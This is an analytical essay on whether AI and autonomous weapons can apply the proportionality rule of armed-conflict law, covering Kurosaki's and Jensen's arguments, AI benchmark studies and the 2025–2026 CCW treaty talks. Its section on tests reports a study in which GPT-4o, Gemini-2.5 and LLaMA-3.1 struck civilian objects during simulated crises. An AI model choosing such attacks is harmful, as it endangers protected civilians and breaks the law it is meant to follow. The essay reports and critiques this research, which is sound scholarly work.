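Still, a numerical threshold for civilian harm can be useful. Commanders who approve a strike have accepted some level of harm whether or not they write it down, and a written threshold gives reviewers something to criticise. Most of that benefit disappears if the government keeps the threshold secret.

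### What the tests measured

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare AI systems with military lawyers or officers on the same proportionality cases, and the closest studies test easier or different tasks.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) is a set of multiple-choice questions that tests language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on military law and doctrine. One question describes an attack that would likely kill 15 civilians and offers a "significant" military advantage, then asks for the main constraint on the attack. The correct answer is that it may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly by remembering this rule, without having to decide whether 15 deaths are too many.

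*WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer, testing models on 136 military scenarios and scoring their compliance with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on portable devices, scored 31.0%. Even the advanced models sometimes misjudged proportionality when an attack had several competing aims. The overall score also covers other rules, so it does not measure how often a model judged proportionality correctly. The correct answer in the hardest cases is also unclear, given how much human experts disagree.

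In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 choose actions in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. An index of tolerated civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

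The attacks on civilian objects are failures of distinction, a rule that is easier to check than proportionality. The harm index covers only one side of the proportionality test, so it cannot show whether greater harm later in a crisis is excessive or reflects more important targets. Drinkall does not claim to measure the models against objectively correct answers. All three models are also old, so the figures are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current models behave.

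*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) addresses proportionality directly, using a computer simulation. A simulated operator and AI adviser spend an hour planning to disable an air-defence network without firing on it, weighing this against the risk of cutting civilian fibre connections. The pair reaches a lawful balance at first but loses it when uncertainty is high. Much of this loss occurs because the model makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the participants have. The result therefore reflects the model's equations and has little bearing on how a real team would judge proportionality.

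*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which the researchers built a replica of a military targeting aid. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the AI's advice, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations of the advice reduced this distrust and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

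The finding counts against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends, though soldiers in an experiment may be more careful than soldiers at war. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quoted a passage in which the paper cites reports that operators in Gaza approved some AI-suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds. The experiments also tested how people use advice, and a soldier can reject good advice as easily as bad advice.

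A better experiment could use the three criteria from *Unreliable Protection*, since none of them needs an agreed right answer. Researchers could give officers and AI systems the same cases and check whether the answers within each group agree. They could then raise the number of civilians at risk, or alter a detail that should make no difference, and see which answers change. No model in *WARBENCH* refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence and dilemmas were the same as elsewhere, which suggests that such a test might find that location affects the models' answers.

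## Whether targeting law is changing, and how the chapter was received

The clearest documented response to Kurosaki's chapter is Jensen's article on precautions in attack, published the same year. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, wrote it for a project on autonomous cyber capabilities at NATO's cyber defence centre. He cites the chapter as forthcoming, quotes it five times and disputes none of what he quotes. This is little evidence of wider influence, since Jensen argued in another 2020 article that the law of armed conflict does not require human judgement in targeting.

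### Jensen's reading of Article 57

Jensen uses Kurosaki to answer the ICRC's view that AI must leave combatants able to make the judgements the targeting rules call for. His own argument rests on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which he reads as prescribing an analysis without requiring a human to carry it out. He concludes that the legal standard for autonomous weapons should be the "best application possible" of the law, rather than the "best application humanly possible". On this view, states need no new law for machines, only rigorous weapons reviews to establish that a system can do the analysis.

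The difficulty is that Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen reads this phrase broadly and cites the conference that drafted the Protocol. Switzerland objected that the phrase might burden junior officers with the high command's responsibility, and several other delegations agreed. Most delegations still wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat. Jensen concludes that the duty also applies to commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle and to the people who research, produce, review and approve it. He sees no accountability gap under this reading.

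The drafting history supports a duty that extends across ranks, but it is little help with machines because the delegations were arguing about which humans should bear the duty. Jensen's solution also creates a problem for his main claim. If the commander who launches the weapon is a person who decides upon the attack, a human still has to assess proportionality, and the ICRC can fairly ask how the commander can do that for a strike the machine chooses hours later.

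Jensen borrows an example from Merel Ekelhof, another writer on autonomous weapons, in which a fighter pilot flies to a target in bad weather and cannot see it well. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the weapon. The pilot neither gathers intelligence nor does any legal analysis. The example is a good answer to the claim that the person firing must judge the attack personally. But it doesn't show that an attack would be lawful if nobody had judged the target, because other people judged this one beforehand.

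He also quotes a harder objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. A system that learns from examples needs each one precisely labelled, for instance as "proportionate" or "excessive". Targeting law is vague, perhaps deliberately, so that commanders can use their judgement and others can challenge them later. Precise labels may therefore be impossible to supply. Jensen replies that technical and conceptual limits are not an insurmountable legal obstacle. He is right that a demanding rule does not in itself ban machines, but a state still may not leave the proportionality assessment to a weapon that cannot meet the rule.

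### How far Kurosaki agrees with Jensen

According to Jensen, Kurosaki notes that the law does not prevent an autonomous weapon from applying proportionality, provided it can do so adequately. The passage Jensen quotes is more cautious than this summary. In it, Kurosaki writes that the modern principle developed through the standard of the reasonable military commander but is "not intrinsically tied to" commanders' judgement. He adds that the principle "could be subject to adaptation" through legal standards that reflect the characteristics of fully autonomous weapons.

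Kurosaki would apparently keep the principle that civilian harm must not be excessive but change the standard lawyers use to apply it. That is a more modest proposal than the chapter's title suggests, though he would still have to specify what the new standard measures. He and Jensen both think the principle can be applied without a human judge. Jensen thinks the present rules already allow this, whereas Kurosaki describes them as human-centred and wants lawyers to rebuild them. Jensen could therefore apply Article 57 as it stands to a doubtful strike by a machine, while Kurosaki would, for now, have to use a standard he considers designed for humans.

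In another quoted passage, Kurosaki writes that the law cannot strictly require soldiers to give up their lives to protect civilians, but that armed forces may expose machines to destruction and so create more chances to save innocent people. Jensen quotes this in a footnote to support the claim that machines lack the human frailties that lead to war crimes. It better supports the case for a special law, stricter than the present one, that could require machines to take risks that soldiers need not take.

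Jensen could reach much the same result without a special law. Article 57 already requires all feasible precautions, and moving closer to check a target is more feasible when the attacker risks only equipment. The present rule may therefore require more of a machine than of a soldier. Kurosaki could still argue for a clearer rule, because an armed force with only a few expensive drones could claim that risking one was not feasible.

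Kurosaki also defends these weapons with the Martens Clause, which their opponents often cite. He argues that the clause expresses the law's humanitarian purpose, which is to protect "the inhabitants and belligerents, no more and no less". If machines protect those people better, the clause would favour using machines. Jensen calls this an interesting twist, but the argument leaves out the clause's references to humanity and public conscience, on which critics rely. It also does not settle who may decide to kill the people the law protects.

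The two lawyers also disagree about follow-up reviews of weapons that learn after deployment. Jensen treats these reviews as part of the existing weapons review process and cites a US Defense Department directive. Kurosaki, in his 2022 article, finds a duty to conduct them hard to derive from Article 36. Kurosaki has the stronger position on what international law requires of all states, because the directive only shows what one government requires of its own armed forces.

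### After the chapter

A robotics project at the National Defense Academy, which Kurosaki calls a first step in the chapter's direction, is weak evidence that anyone has acted on the idea. The academy's newsletter covered the project in March 2018, seven months before his West Point talk, so the talk cannot have prompted it. Teppei Tsujita led the project, which aimed to make armed conflict more humane. The system would help human operators make judgments, which fits the commander-centred test at least as well as a computer-centred one.

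Other lawyers have since discussed how the law might adapt. Martin (2025) argues that IHL needs adjusting because machines would struggle with proportionality in some settings. Because this argument is based on machines' weaknesses, it leads more naturally to limits on their use than to a law that makes the most of their abilities. Vestner (2024) comes closer to Kurosaki's subject by discussing how AI makes targeting law more mechanical and objective, though a change that results from armed forces using AI is different from a reform that states adopt deliberately. These similarities do not show that either writer drew on the chapter.

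Sari (2026) describes target selection as a process of many stages, which raises a difficulty for both sides. If people handle some stages and software handles others, neither "human-centred" nor "computer-centred" describes the whole process, and a legal standard would have to specify which stage it governs.

### The positions of the ICRC and Japan

In an August 2026 working paper on the elements of a binding treaty, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a house becomes a military objective only if, for example, fighters use it. Under these limits, a machine would not have to decide the hardest questions of distinction, such as whether a person is surrendering. The proportionality test would still apply, because a tank can stand next to a school.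 In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

Japan's position fits poorly with Kurosaki's proposal, because the weapons it has declined to develop are the kind for which he wants a special law. In a November 2020 statement that Kurosaki quotes, the foreign ministry said that some autonomy could reduce human error and save personnel, and it promised to take part in international rule-making. Kurosaki infers that the government has not ruled out developing such weapons within the limits of the law. He points to its 2022 innovation strategy, which promotes research on AI for national defence.

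Some armed forces may already have used fully autonomous weapons. Kurosaki cites a 2021 report to the UN Security Council in which a panel of experts described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made weapon programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. Such use could in principle help change customary law. But custom requires states to act in the belief that the law permits or requires what they do, and an unexplained deployment is little evidence of that belief.

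### The treaty talks

States have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The latest round of expert talks began in 2024. Its mandate was to agree on elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly.

The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), allows states to use lethal autonomous weapons only in accordance with IHL, including proportionality. It also bars states from making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. Neither provision would change the proportionality test. The wording on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was more contentious. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the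 draft proposed such judgement and control as a way to make these systems comply with IHL.

The position of this phrase in the draft mattered legally. *CCW Report vol 14 no 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records that the chair moved it from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. Its original position would have supported the ICRC's claim that the law already requires human judgement. Its new position makes it look more like a new duty, which leaves room for Jensen's view that no such duty exists yet. The move does not settle what the present law means, but it shows how carefully governments avoided answering that question.

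The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a transcript of the preparatory meeting that followed, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch lists what the states agreed on:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons
- confirmation that IHL applies to them
- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law
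- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, based on being able to understand its use and expected effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

This moves towards required human control. A computer-centred test would need the machine's own assessment to be the legal standard, and nothing in the list makes it so. The measures covering a weapon's whole life are closer to Kurosaki's 2022 proposal for continuing review. They are compatible with either approach, because engineers would have to test and correct a system whether or not a person approved each strike.

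It is less clear how much human control the report requires. Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. Governments that accept the ICRC's reading of IHL and governments that share Jensen's could both agree with the first part of that statement, though the former could conclude that the law requires a human judgement for each attack and the latter that it requires none. The consensus on the report's wording therefore leaves this disagreement largely unresolved.

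Russia took a similar position at the preparatory meeting. Its delegate called human control an important means of ensuring compliance, but wanted each state to choose the form of control and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, which is close to the humanitarian forecast that Kurosaki's argument depends on. A state can evidently use that forecast to oppose any new rules, including the special law that Kurosaki wants.

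Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists on its meeting page a revised draft circulated on 3 September, one day before the group adopted the report. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement among 128 countries as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

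The Review Conference in November ended early on the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the expert group will keep drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether they should be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weakened agreement to opposition from major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that a large majority of the convention's parties supported a binding instrument.

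*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces two reactions to the talks' outcome, a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. In a release, the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward, while campaigners in a news report called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. The ministry has a point, since the earlier mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, but a drafting mandate creates no duties for armed forces in the meantime.

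Jensen predicted in 2020 that proposed bans were unlikely to succeed, and so far he has been right. Part of his reasoning was that the law gave no ground for banning weapons that comply with it. The talks fell short of a negotiating mandate after powerful states objected, which lends little support to that reasoning. Until states agree on something binding, lawyers judging a machine's strike must still apply the 1977 proportionality rule and its customary equivalent.
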